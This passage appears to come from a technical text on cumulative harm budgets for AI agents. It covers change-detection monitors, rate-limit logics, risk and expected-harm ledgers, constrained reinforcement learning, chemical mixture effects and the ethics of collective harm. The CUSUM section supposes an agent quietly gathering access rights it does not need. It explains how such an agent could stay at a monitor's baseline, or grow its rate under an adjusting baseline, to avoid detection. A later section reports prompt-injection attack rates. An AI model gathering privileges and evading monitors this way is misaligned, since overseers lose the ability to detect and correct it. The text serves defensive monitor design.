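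Fading totals are accurate when the harm fades. If each job heats a machine by a few degrees, and the machine loses a tenth of its excess heat every minute, then s measures that excess. An agent that keeps the excess at 9.9 degrees for years does no damage if the machine tolerates ten. Access rights don't fade. A right the agent received last year lets it read as much as one it received today, unless somebody has revoked it.

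### Adding up the excess

The company may also want to notice when the agent starts to behave differently. Hallé gives two typical rules from the monitoring of medical data. The first notifies the user when a value is three standard deviations above or below its mean. The second does so when two out of three successive values are more than two standard deviations from the mean on the same side. If the mean is fixed in advance, the first rule is equivalent to a pair of per-step limits. The second also uses the two previous values, but neither rule would ever flag a value that is 1.9 standard deviations too high every day.

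The statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to detect such small, lasting changes in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), a paper on quality control in industry. In his *cumulative-sum test*, the monitor subtracts a baseline k from each value and adds up what is left, but never lets the score fall below zero:

S ← max(0, S + c − k).

The method raises an alarm when the score S reaches a level h. Suppose the company chooses a baseline of three grants a day and an alarm level of 10. If the agent receives five grants a day, the score rises by two each day and reaches 10 on the fifth day. At four grants a day, the alarm comes on the tenth day. A day with fewer than three grants lowers the score, but never below zero, so a quiet month doesn't build up credit that the agent can use later.

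The score equals the largest excess over any run of days that ends today, or zero if there was no excess. The alarm therefore goes off exactly when some run of m days contains at least h + km grants. This is the same limit as the token bucket's, with h as the bucket size and k as the refill. The main difference is that the bucket blocks the action at the limit, while the test calls for somebody to investigate. The test also shares the bucket's weakness, because an agent that receives exactly three rights a day never raises the score above zero but has 1,095 rights after a year.

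Page's test is most useful when normal behaviour varies by chance, and its designer has to weigh false alarms against delay. Suppose the agent receives four rights with probability 1/4 and two with probability 3/4 on a normal day. When it starts to collect rights it doesn't need, these probabilities swap. The average rises from 2.5 a day to 3.5, but no single day looks unusual, because both two and four occur in normal work. With a baseline of three, each day moves the score up or down by one.

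The average waiting times follow from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the score goes up, and let dᵢ be the average number of days it takes to get from i to i + 1 for the first time. From zero, this takes 1/p days on average. From a higher score, the first day may bring the score down, and it then has to climb back, so

dᵢ = 1/p + ((1 − p)/p) × dᵢ₋₁.

Adding up d₀ to dₕ₋₁ gives the average time until the alarm for a score that starts at zero.

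| Alarm level h | Average time to a false alarm (p = 1/4) | Average delay after the change (p = 3/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 days | 5 days |
| 5 | 716 days | 9 days |
| 10 | 177,124 days, or about 485 years | 19 days |

Raising the alarm level by one roughly triples the time between false alarms but adds only about two days to the delay. The agent still collects about 19 more rights than usual during a delay of 19 days. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that if the days are independent and the designer knows the probabilities before and after the change, no test with as few false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

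These figures assume that the agent doesn't react to the test. An agent that knows the baseline can avoid detection indefinitely by staying at or below it. If a company keeps adjusting the baseline, the agent can even increase its rate without being detected. For example, if the company sets k each month at 10% above the previous month's average and the agent receives 5% more rights every month, the score never rises. After two years, the agent is receiving more than three times as many rights per month as at the start.

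### Writing rate limits as formulas

Rules with several windows, counts and conditions are easy to misread in ordinary language, so researchers write them in *temporal logics*, formal languages with symbols for words such as "always" and "since". A *metric* temporal logic can also express durations, such as "within 600 seconds".

*Offline Trace Checking of Quantitative Properties of Service-Based Applications* (Bianculli, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2018) uses a language of this kind called SOLOIST, which adds counts and averages over time windows. SOLOIST is based on a study of more than 900 written requirements for software services, taken from research papers and an industrial partner. The requirements repeatedly included limits on average response times and on the number of events in a period.

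One of their examples concerns a cash machine. In slightly simplified notation, it is

G( logOff → C[600, ≤ 3](withdraw) ).

G stands for "always", the arrow for "if … then", and C for a count over the last 600 seconds. In words, whenever a customer logs off, there must have been at most three withdrawals in the previous ten minutes.

The formula is more precise than the sentence, and it shows two weaknesses. The first is that the rule applies only when a customer logs off, so a customer could make twenty withdrawals, wait ten minutes and then log off without breaking it. The designer can get an ordinary sliding window by replacing "logOff" with "withdraw", so that the condition applies at every withdrawal. The second weakness is that C is defined as false at any time before 600 seconds on the log's clock. If the log starts at zero and a customer logs off after five minutes, the checker reports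 a violation even if the customer has withdrawn nothing.

Another of their formulas allows at most two balance inquiries per minute in the ten minutes before the customer logs off. It divides those ten minutes into separate one-minute periods, measured back from the log-off, and limits the highest count in any period. As with any fixed window, a customer can make two inquiries at the end of one period and two more at the start of the next. A third formula requires the average response time of an account check to be below five seconds in any 15 minutes. A period with one 60-second wait would satisfy it if the other 19 checks took two seconds each, because the average would be 4.9 seconds.

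To check a log, Bianculli and colleagues translate each formula into one with whole-number counters. A typical condition requires a counter to be one higher at the next moment whenever a certain event occurs. A solver then determines whether the complete log meets all the conditions. The method works only after the run has finished, so it suits audits but can't block an action.

SOLOIST's counts treat a withdrawal of $20 and one of $2,000 alike. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, extend a more expressive logic, whose rules can refer to individual people, objects and amounts. They add operations modelled on those of the database language SQL, including sums and averages, and give an algorithm for monitoring the resulting rules. In a language of this kind, the company could require that, for every agent and at every moment,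 that agent's purchases in the last 30 days total at most $1,000. The monitor has to keep a separate sum for each agent. Otherwise two agents that spend $600 each would together break the rule, although neither has exceeded its own limit.

*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes software for monitoring such rules. The software processes events as a sequence of timestamped *relations*, which are tables of facts such as "agent 7 bought something for $99". A relation is a set, so it can contain the same fact only once. If agent 7 buys two $99 machines in the same second and the log puts both purchases in one table, they become a single entry and the sum is $99 too low. The company can prevent this by giving every purchase a unique number.

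## Budgets on expected harm and on the probability of harm

A monitor can read the price of a $99 machine from the order, but other harms are still uncertain when the agent acts. Suppose the company's agent also installs software updates, and each update has a 0.001 probability of deleting customer data. The company can set a budget for the probability that a run causes any harm, or for the average harm per run. Either budget can work much like the $1,000 budget, except that the amount deducted for each action is an estimate.

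### How small chances add up

If the updates are independent and each has a probability p of deleting data, the chance of at least one deletion in n updates is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, by the same reasoning as for random inspection. With p = 0.001 and 1,000 updates, that chance is 63%.

A simpler bound holds without independence. The chance that A or B happens is the chance of A plus the chance of B, minus the chance of both, so it is never more than the sum of the two individual chances. Applying this repeatedly to n updates gives a chance of at most np, called the *union bound*.

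| Updates | Chance of harm if independent | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 500 | 39% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% |

The bound is close while np is small and useless once np reaches 1. But the formula for independent steps can be too low. Suppose a bug will hit exactly one of the company's 1,000 servers, and nobody knows which. Each update has a 0.1% chance of deleting data, but updating all 1,000 servers is certain to cause a deletion. If all 1,000 updates succeed or fail together, the chance of any deletion is only 0.1%.

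Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that the lower figure doesn't require full independence, only that each step has at most a chance p of failing if all earlier steps went well. The server with the bug doesn't meet this condition, because each successful update makes the next one more likely to fail.

Measuring how often steps fail together can give a tighter bound on risk than the union bound. For two steps, one can add their failure probabilities and subtract the chance that both fail. For three steps, subtracting the overlap of every pair can subtract too much. If the three steps always fail together, with probability p, the calculation gives 3p − 3p = 0, although the true chance is p. Li shows that this calculation gives a lower bound on the risk, whereas a safety case needs an upper bound. In tests on a two-step system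 that detects and then classifies network attacks, a direct audit of joint failures gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the union bound. When the audit was too small, the result was worse than the union bound.

Limiting the chance of harm at each step to Δ/n keeps the total chance of harm over n steps within an allowance Δ. For example, an allowance of 1% over 1,000 updates allows a 0.001% chance of harm per update. This is the same rule as the B/H per-step limit, so it also requires a known number of steps. If every step has at least some fixed positive chance of harm, given that no harm has occurred so far, the total chance of harm approaches 100% as the number of steps grows.

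If a company restores its 1% allowance after every day without an accident, the chance of harm can reach 63% within 100 days. The company might be tempted to do this because the risks it already took did no damage.

Some safeguards for agents have the same limitation. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate phone apps. A model gives each proposed tap or swipe a risk score, and the agent carries out the action only if its score is below a threshold. *CORA* sets the threshold using examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. With 999 examples and a risk budget of 5%, it would use the highest threshold that lets through at most 49 harmful actions. The probability that the next proposed action is both harmful and executed is then guaranteed to be at most 5%, provided the examples and the new action are *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries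 no information.

In one test, the agent executed 90% of the actions, and 2.4% of all actions were both harmful and executed, well within the budget. But at that rate, a 50-step task would include 1.2 harmful actions on average. The threshold is a better-calibrated per-step check, so the expected number of harmful actions still grows with the length of the run.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) instead calibrates on whole runs, so its guarantee applies to each run rather than each step. The runs must be exchangeable, but the steps within a run can depend on each other. It can combine the step risks with the formula for independent steps, which allows a different probability at each step. Under this formula, a run of seven steps with a 10% risk each has a 52% risk.

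### Dividing a risk allowance unevenly

Dividing a risk allowance equally among jobs wastes much of it when their risks differ widely. Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of losing data over ten jobs. Nine are routine updates with a 0.1% risk each, and the tenth, which moves the whole database, has a 4% risk. Equal shares of 0.5% would block the move, even though the risks of all ten jobs add up to 4.9%.

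The union bound allows any division whose shares add up to the allowance. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, therefore treat risk as a resource to spend where it brings the most benefit. Their example is a racing car that must not hit a wall. Random disturbances push the car off course, so no plan is entirely safe, and a smaller share of risk at some point requires a wider margin from the wall there. On a straight, a wide margin costs nothing, but at a corner it costs time. Their method works as follows:

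1. Divide the allowance equally among all points and walls.
2. Compute the best plan that keeps the margins these shares require.
3. Where a margin didn't restrict the plan, lower the share towards the risk that the plan actually runs there.
4. Divide the freed risk equally among the places where a margin did restrict the plan, and go back to step 2.

No round can make the plan worse, because the old plan remains possible after step 3 and step 4 only adds options. The shares never add up to more than the allowance, so the union bound guarantees that the limit holds throughout.

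Ono and Williams tested the method on 237 random problems with ten time steps, two walls and an allowance of 5%, so each share started at 0.25%. The average control effort was 0.091, compared with 0.350 for an older, more cautious method. The actual chance of hitting a wall was 3.8%, while the older method's plans had a chance below 0.001% and so left nearly all of the allowance unused. The new method isn't certain to find the best division of the allowance, but in these tests its results were at least close to the best from slower methods.

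The planner has to know all the steps and the distribution of the disturbances in advance. An agent that receives its tasks one at a time can't tell how much risk it will need for later tasks.

### A ledger of expected harm

Such an agent can instead keep a running total of the *expected harm* of its actions. The expected harm of an action is the probability that it goes wrong multiplied by the damage if it does. If a deletion costs the company $50,000, an update with a 0.001 chance of causing one has an expected harm of $50. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, split the damage into its severity and its reach, by analogy with how banks calculate expected losses on loans.

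The expected harm of a sequence is the sum of the expected harms of its actions, whether or not the actions are independent. If a thousand updates have an average expected harm of $50, their total expected harm is $50,000. Counting each failure as a harm of 1 gives the union bound, because the probability of at least one failure can't exceed the expected number of failures.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, build a ledger on this basis. Their system sits between an agent and its tools. For each proposed action it can execute the action directly, have it verified, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment), ask the user to clarify, ask a person to approve, or refuse. Damage is on a scale from 0 to 1. The optional ledger adds a rule:

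1. The ledger starts at zero and has a budget B.
2. When the system is about to execute an action directly, it estimates the action's expected harm, r.
3. If the ledger plus r would exceed B, the action goes to a stronger check instead.
4. Otherwise, the system executes the action and adds r to the ledger.

Suppose the budget for expected harm is 0.08 and 0.07 has already been charged. An action with a 5% chance of doing damage of 0.4 would add 0.02 and bring the total to 0.09, which is over the budget, so the action needs a stronger check.

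Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected total harm of all directly executed actions is at most B if each charge is at least as large as the action's true expected harm, given everything the system knows at that point. The proof averages each action's expected harm and its charge over all possible runs, then adds up the steps to show that the expected total harm is no more than the average total charge. The ledger keeps the total charge within B in every run, so its average can't exceed B either. The steps may depend on each other, because each charge already takes into account what happened before.

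Even well-calibrated estimates may not meet the condition on the charges, because they are right only on average. If 5% of the actions rated at 5% fail, some of those actions may still have had a true risk of 2% and others of 8%, and the charge for the riskier ones is too small. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the result "conditional accounting, not a reliability guarantee". The result also leaves out the harm from actions that went through a check and failed anyway.

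They tested the ledger in a simulation with 20 repetitions of 6,000 runs, each 20 actions long, and found that it made outcomes worse. Both versions in the following table used the same amount of computing for checks. A run counts as seriously harmful if at least one failed action did damage of 0.45 or more.

| Version | Seriously harmful runs | Average harm per run | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
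| Without the ledger | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| With the ledger, B = 0.08 | 11.82% | 0.167 | 4.3% |

The ledger counts actions against the budget in the order they arrive. Once the ledger is full, the system sends even low-risk actions to stronger checks. If the amount of computing is fixed, this leaves less for checking dangerous actions. Ono and Williams do the opposite by moving risk and caution to where they matter most.

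The condition on the charges failed for 54% of the directly executed actions, but the harm from these actions was only 2% above the budget at B = 0.08 and 10% above it at B = 0.04, presumably because errors in both directions largely cancelled out. The larger gap came from actions that had gone through a check, which the ledger doesn't count. These actions caused about half of the average harm per run, 0.086.

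Zhang and colleagues separately tested a fixed threshold, which sends every action with a higher estimated expected harm to a stronger check. The table's version without the ledger had this threshold switched off, so the experiments don't compare the two rules directly. The researchers used 40,000 calibration records to choose a threshold that would keep the average harm per directly executed action below a target, with 90% confidence. At a target of 0.014, the system executed 62.3% of actions directly, and those actions had a true average harm of 0.0035. The true average didn't exceed the target in any test, though stricter targets required more records before the method could certify any threshold.

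The threshold's guarantee therefore held up better than the ledger's, but it limits only the average expected harm per action. At 0.014 per action, a run of 20 actions could have an expected harm of up to 0.28, and a run of 200 up to 2.8. The ledger's budget would be 0.08 for both. A company that needs a ceiling for the whole run still has to track some form of total, and these results suggest using more checks to enforce it, or planning ahead so that early actions don't use it up. All the figures come from a simulator with assumed values, such as that human approval removes 96% of failures, so they may not carry over to real agents.

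### Errors in the estimates

Small errors in the estimated harm of each action can add up to a large error in the total. If the estimates of expected harm are too low by e on average, the total after n actions is too low by ne on average. Random errors accumulate more slowly. If they are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, their variances add up to nσ², so the total error has a standard deviation of σ√n.

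The following figures are for a bias of $0.50 and a random error of $5 per action.

| Actions | Error from the bias | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $5 |
| 100 | $50 | $50 |
| 400 | $200 | $100 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $500 |

For a single action, the bias is a tenth of the random error, so a test on single actions could easily miss it. After 10,000 actions, the total bias is ten times the total random error.

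Random errors also add up faster if they have a common cause. If the errors of any two actions have a correlation of 0.1, the typical total error after 400 actions is about $640 instead of $100, and for long runs it grows almost in proportion to n. Such correlation is likely when one model makes all the estimates, because it may give wrong estimates for every action of a certain kind. Nagaraj and Lee prove a related result: when many agents share one underlying model, the risk from that model doesn't average out, however many agents there are.

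An agent that prefers actions with low estimated harm tends to choose ones whose harm has been underestimated, even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose that at each step it can choose among ten ways of doing a job, all with the same true expected harm, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $5. If it always chooses the option with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about $7.70 too low on average, and over 400 steps the ledger will understate the total expected harm by about $3,100. Decision theorists call this the *optimiser's curse*, and it occurs even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

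Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their threshold. A guarantee for all actions below it doesn't cover a subset selected from them, because that subset may contain most of the harmful ones. Their remedy is to calibrate on the actions that the complete system would execute after making all its choices. This works as long as the agent keeps choosing in the same way, so retraining it or giving it new tools requires recalibration.

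Larger errors do more damage. When Zhang and colleagues halved all estimated probabilities in their simulation, the share of seriously harmful runs rose from 7.0% to 16.6%. Li applied a calibrated attack classifier to network traffic from a different dataset. The method is supposed to produce a set of possible labels that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. On the new traffic, the sets never contained the right label, even where the classifier's best guess was right in 78% of cases. An operator could have noticed the failure, because nearly all the sets were empty.

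### Training an agent to stay within a budget

Besides checking a finished agent against a budget, developers can train the agent to respect it. The usual framework is the *Markov decision process*, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the cost and the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the aim is to minimise one cost while keeping others within limits (Altman, 1999, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*). For the company, this could mean finishing the work as quickly as possible while keeping the expected damage per run within a budget.

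A common training method applies a penalty to each unit of damage. The penalty rises while the average damage is above the budget and falls while it is below, much like the penalty per unit of cost in *Proactive Service Agents*. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), applies such a budget to language models. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness within the harm budget.

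A policy can meet a budget on expected harm and still have very bad runs. If it causes no harm in nine runs out of ten and 100 units in the tenth, its average is 10, so it meets an expected budget of 10. But in one run out of ten, it causes ten times the harm that a per-run budget of 10 allows. This matters when a single bad run does the damage. If a company's web shop goes down when its monthly bill passes $1,000, low bills in earlier months don't prevent the outage.

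A budget on expected harm gives a weak guarantee for single runs. If harm is never negative, the share of runs with total harm of B or more can't exceed the average harm per run divided by B. To make sure that at most 1% of runs reach a harm of 10, the company could set the expected budget at 0.1. This is safe but usually far too strict, since a policy that causes a harm of exactly 5 in every run would exceed the budget even though it never reaches 10.

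*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in simulated robots. One task was to balance a double pendulum with a safety budget of 40 per run. Standard methods met the budget on average, but they stayed under it from some starting positions and went well over it from others. Limiting the average harm in the worst runs, instead of in all runs, still left many runs over budget.

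### The remaining budget as part of the state

In the usual constrained process, a policy sees the situation but not what it has already spent. An agent with $900 left and one with $50 left then behave alike in the same situation, so the policy must either waste money in the first case or overspend in the second. Sootla and colleagues solve this by adding the remaining budget to the state:

1. At the start of a run, the remaining budget z equals the full budget.
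2. After each action, the safety cost of that action reduces z.
3. As long as z is zero or more, the agent incurs the normal cost of its task. Once z is negative, the cost is infinite.

The agent now only has to minimise a single average cost. They prove that if the best policy in the new process has a finite average cost, it stays within the budget with probability 1 and performs at least as well on average as any other policy that does. This is because any chance of an infinite cost makes the average infinite. With a budget of 10, the policy that costs 100 in every tenth run has an infinite average cost, so it can't be the best if another policy has a finite one.

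Suppose a rule forbids any chance of exceeding a harm budget. If every useful action has a 0.1% chance of doing damage above the budget, only an agent that does nothing satisfies the rule. For such harms, a company has to accept some probability of harm and limit that probability, as Ono and Williams do.

Computers can't train with an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one. A policy may then accept a small chance of exceeding the budget. On a simple pendulum task with a budget of 30, every test run of their method stayed within the budget, while some runs of the standard methods exceeded it. In a harder navigation task, a few runs of their method still went over. In the double-pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but penalties of 10,000 or more led to more, which they attribute to numerical problems. When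 they removed the remaining budget from the state in that task, the agent left much of the budget unused and performed considerably worse.

A single policy can also learn to handle many budgets, because the budget is the starting value of z. However, the method doesn't prevent violations during training, and afterwards it relies on what the agent has learned. A prepaid card blocks overspending regardless of what the agent has learned, so it is useful to combine the two.

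*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) extends the approach to language models. Its method leaves the model unchanged, tracks a safety state as the model generates text, and uses a small additional network to evaluate possible continuations. The paper claims the first theoretical guarantee of safety with probability 1 for this kind of method. Any such guarantee depends on the cost function, so it doesn't cover harmful text that the function scores as harmless.

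*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents with tools that sets one harm budget for all steps and focuses on rare, severe outcomes. Before each action, the system samples several possible results and estimates the harm of each. It averages the worst of these estimates, giving the most weight to the most severe, and compares the average with what is left of the budget. In tests with the model Llama3-70B, the success rate of attacks that put malicious instructions in the prompt fell from 87.75% to 43.50%. For attacks that hid instructions in outside material, it fell from 45.50% to 13.95%. The agent did slightly better at its ordinary tasks with the defence than without it.

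These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the shared budget contributed. The check also doesn't guarantee that the run stays within its budget. If the "worst part" means the worst 5% of outcomes, an action can pass with an almost 5% chance of causing more harm than the remaining budget allows. Over 20 steps, chances of that size compound to about 64%.

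## Threshold harms and harms that do not simply add

The budgets so far limit a total, such as dollars spent or risk taken. The company actually wants to limit harm, which doesn't always rise in proportion to the total. A $990 cloud bill does the web shop no damage, but a $1,089 bill takes it offline. For some kinds of harm, adding up the effects of single actions also gives a total that is too high or too low.

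### Three shapes of harm

The simplest harm is proportional to the total. If the agent buys machines that nobody needs, the company loses a dollar for every dollar spent, from the first to the thousandth. A budget of B then caps the loss at B. Overrunning it by 1% adds only 1% to the loss, so the exact size of the budget doesn't matter much.

For a threshold harm, the exact figure matters a great deal. A budget of up to $1,000 rules out the suspension of the web shop, but a higher one doesn't, so cutting the budget from $1,500 to $1,100 still gives the company no guarantee against suspension. The threshold applies to the whole bill, so if the staff spend up to $300 a month on the same account, the agent's budget has to be $700 or less.

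Suppose the provider keeps its limit secret, and the company thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between $500 and $1,500. Only a budget of $500 or less now rules out an outage, and each further $100 adds ten percentage points to the worst-case chance of one. The shop still goes down all at once, but within this range the expected harm rises linearly with the total.

A third kind of harm accelerates. Suppose the agent sometimes restarts the web shop, which takes it offline for a minute each time. Customers forgive one short interruption but not many in a day, so m minutes offline cost the company m² dollars. The first minute costs $1 and the twentieth costs $39. A budget of 20 minutes caps the loss at $400, and a budget of ten minutes caps it at $100. But two agents with a budget of 20 minutes each can together take the shop offline for 40 minutes, which costs $1,600, twice the sum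 of their separate caps.

| Shape of the harm | Worst harm within a budget B | With half the budget | With two agents that each have B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | B times the harm per unit | half as much | twice as much |
| Absent until a threshold T | none if B is at most T, otherwise all of it | the same, unless this brings the budget down to T | none only if 2B is at most T |
| Accelerating, as the square of the total | B² | a quarter as much | four times as much |

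Testing each agent or action on its own can easily underestimate an accelerating harm, because such tests cover only the flat beginning of the curve. Toxicologists have measured how large the underestimate can be.

### Eight chemicals below their no-effect levels

Toxicologists usually test chemicals one at a time. They often report a *no-observed-effect concentration*, the highest tested concentration whose effect doesn't differ statistically from that of no chemical. In *Something from "nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) examined the combined effect of several chemicals, each present below its own no-observed-effect concentration.

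They chose eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, genistein, parabens and benzophenones. They tested them on genetically modified yeast that responds measurably when a chemical activates the oestrogen receptor. Kortenkamp, in *Endocrine Disruption*, a talk about this work, describes the low-dose experiment:

1. The researchers measured how the yeast responded to each chemical alone at a range of concentrations, and fitted a curve to the results.
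2. From each curve they calculated the concentration that produces 1% of the largest possible effect, known as the EC1.
3. They mixed all eight chemicals, each at half its EC1, so that no single one dominated.
4. They compared the response to the mixture with the predictions of several models.

At these doses, the expected response to each of the eight chemicals alone was too small to measure, but the mixture produced a clear response. This response was far larger than the sum of the eight separate effects, and also larger than the value given by the formula for independent events, which is the same formula used to calculate the chance of at least one failure in many updates.

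The prediction that fitted was *concentration addition*, which adds doses instead of effects. It measures each dose as a fraction of the concentration at which that chemical alone produces a given effect. Eight chemicals, each at half its EC1, then act together like one chemical at four times its EC1.

Adding effects gives the same result as adding doses only when the effect is proportional to the dose, as a calculation with a standard S-shaped curve shows. According to Kortenkamp, the steepness of such curves is between 1 and 2 for many oestrogenic chemicals in this test. With a steepness of 2, the effect at low doses grows roughly with the square of the dose, so half the EC1 produces only 0.25% of the maximum effect. Adding eight such effects gives 2%, but adding the eight doses gives four times the EC1, which produces 14%. With a steepness of 1, the low end of the curve is almost straight,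 and both methods give about 4%.

The same curve shows that testing a chemical alone is a poor way to measure its contribution to a mixture. With a steepness of 2, removing one of the eight chemicals lowers the mixture's effect from 14% to 11%, a drop about eleven times as large as that chemical's effect alone.

A chemical may also have an effect at its no-observed-effect concentration that is too small to distinguish from random variation in the measurements. Kortenkamp notes that in many tests, researchers can't reliably measure even an effect that is 10% of the maximum. In another test, his group used the fitted curve to estimate that a form of the pesticide DDT had 9% of the maximum effect at its no-observed-effect concentration. This concentration tends to be higher when researchers test fewer doses or when the measurements vary more, so poorer experiments tend to make a chemical look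 safer.

Kortenkamp also describes a mixture of eleven weak chemicals and the natural hormone oestradiol, with 50,000 parts of the chemicals to one part of the hormone. Oestradiol alone produced a reading of about 0.4. None of the eleven chemicals produced a measurable response alone at the concentrations used, but together they nearly doubled the hormone's effect.

Separate limits on each chemical can't prevent such effects, but a budget can if it adds up the right quantity. Regulators could divide each dose by the chemical's EC1 and limit the sum, just as the company adds up prices. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp found that *toxicity equivalency factors*, which convert each chemical into an equivalent amount of a reference chemical, predicted the mixture's effect well. These factors are weights in a sum, so the harm depends on a single total, even though it still accelerates as that total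 grows.

The result applies to chemicals that activate the same receptor, and the experiments used yeast. In an animal, one chemical may change how quickly the body breaks down another. Kortenkamp doesn't rule out that this would make some mixtures do more damage than the total predicts.

### Acts that seem to make no difference

Each chemical in the mixture seemed harmless when tested alone. Philosophers have argued for decades about acts that seem harmless even when everybody else does the same. The best-known example is Derek Parfit's 1984 case of the harmless torturers. Nefsky retells it in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* with a thousand-setting dial that controls an electric current through a victim. Each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one setting. The victim can't feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings, but at the highest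 one he is in agony. Each torturer can argue that his own turn made no difference.

Parfit answers that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm somebody. Nefsky objects that this leaves open which acts belong to the set. A torturer who makes no difference to the pain can claim that his act isn't one of those that cause it.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends the view that only the consequences of an act matter. He argues that each act in such cases has a chance of making a difference after all. His main example is a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect is

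1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken,

exactly as if the butcher ordered one chicken for every chicken sold. The number 25 doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the effect larger by the same factor. More generally, if n acts together cause a harm of size H and each is equally likely to be the one that triggers it, then each has an expected harm of H/n.

Kagan then corrects a detail in this account. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the final number of purchases, not on the customer's place in the queue. If 67 people buy a chicken on the same day, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have for 66, so none of the 67 made a difference, not even the one who bought the fiftieth chicken. If exactly 50 people buy one, each of them made a difference, because with 49 the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer. The chance of making a difference is still 1 in 25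 if all totals are equally likely.

The torturers are a harder case for Kagan, because the current seems to cause pain without any such trigger. He argues that this is impossible. If the victim is asked at each setting whether he is in pain, he says no at the lowest and yes at the highest, so his answer must change somewhere in between. At least one turn of the dial therefore changes how he feels. The change may be slight, for example from reporting mild discomfort ten times in a hundred to eleven. Kagan concludes that all cases of this kind involve triggers, some with many small ones and some with a few large ones. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post that answers Nefsky's criticism of such views, adds that many tiny differences and a few large ones have much the same expected value.

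In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky doubts that a change in the cause of a harm must change the harm itself. If an act raises the sea by a trillionth of a metre, it doesn't follow that anybody is worse off. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* goes further and argues that some harms have no sharp cutoff, so there may be no fact about whether one more contribution plays any part in them.

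In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) accepts for the sake of argument that every case has a trigger, but disputes that one act has a 1/n chance of setting it off. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one extra shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000. The actual chance is far smaller, because sales never exceed 16,000.

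How much smaller depends on how sales vary. Suppose they follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500. The chance that one more purchase takes sales from 18,000 to 18,001 is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect is 0.00000006 shirts. If average sales were 18,000 with the same variation, the chance would be about 1 in 1,250 and the expected effect would be four shirts, four times Kagan's figure. As Budolfson argues, the chance of triggering the harm depends mainly on the distance to the threshold. Kagan's figure is right only for somebody who has no idea how far away it is.

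Budolfson believes that real supply chains contain many such buffers, and he stresses that even small ones are enough if they are reliable. His evidence consists of examples, such as shops throwing away unsold meat and ranchers tending to raise as many cattle as they can afford to feed. His logical point doesn't depend on how these markets work, because 1/n doesn't follow merely from not knowing how many other people will act.

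Nefsky raises a different problem, which arises even if the expected harm of each act is large enough to count. She compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a large car for fun most Sundays, heats a swimming pool and flies often, with Ms. Green, who lives modestly and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Lavish's Sunday drives and one of Green's trips may produce the same emissions and the same pleasure. Anyone who judges each trip by its expected harm must then condemn both or permit both, although most people would object only to the way Lavish lives. Any method that judges trips one at a time has this difficulty, just as a per-step check can't distinguish the first $99 purchase from the eleventh. A yearly limit on each person's emissions would distinguish the two women.

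### When the running total is known

The arguments on both sides are about people who act without knowing the total. A company with a monitor can track the total, so several of those arguments' premises do not hold for it.

Kagan's calculation assumes that the customer doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold. Kagan then imagines a light at the counter that is green for most purchases and yellow when the next one will trigger an order. A purchase does no harm when the light is green and certainly does harm when it is yellow. The average effect over all 25 purchases is unchanged, but no single purchase has that effect. The company's monitor works like this light. With $99 purchases, a $1,000 threshold and nobody else on the account, none of the first ten purchases can take the shop offline, and the eleventh certainly will.

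Budolfson's buffer, the reliable distance from the threshold that makes a single purchase harmless in the T-shirt case, doesn't last if the total never resets. Richard's sales start again from zero every month, so they can stay below 18,000 forever. The agent's total only grows, so each purchase uses up some of the buffer, and an agent that keeps buying will eventually pass every threshold, however far away it was at the start.

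In the case of the torturers, other people perform the other 999 acts. When one agent takes all the steps, it can't point to anyone else, and the ledger lists every act in the set. Judging the acts together also avoids an odd result of judging them one at a time. If the agent buys twelve machines for $1,188, leaving out any one of them would still have cost $1,089 and taken the shop offline, so none of the twelve purchases, judged singly, made a difference. A budget avoids the question by blocking the eleventh purchase when the agent attempts it.

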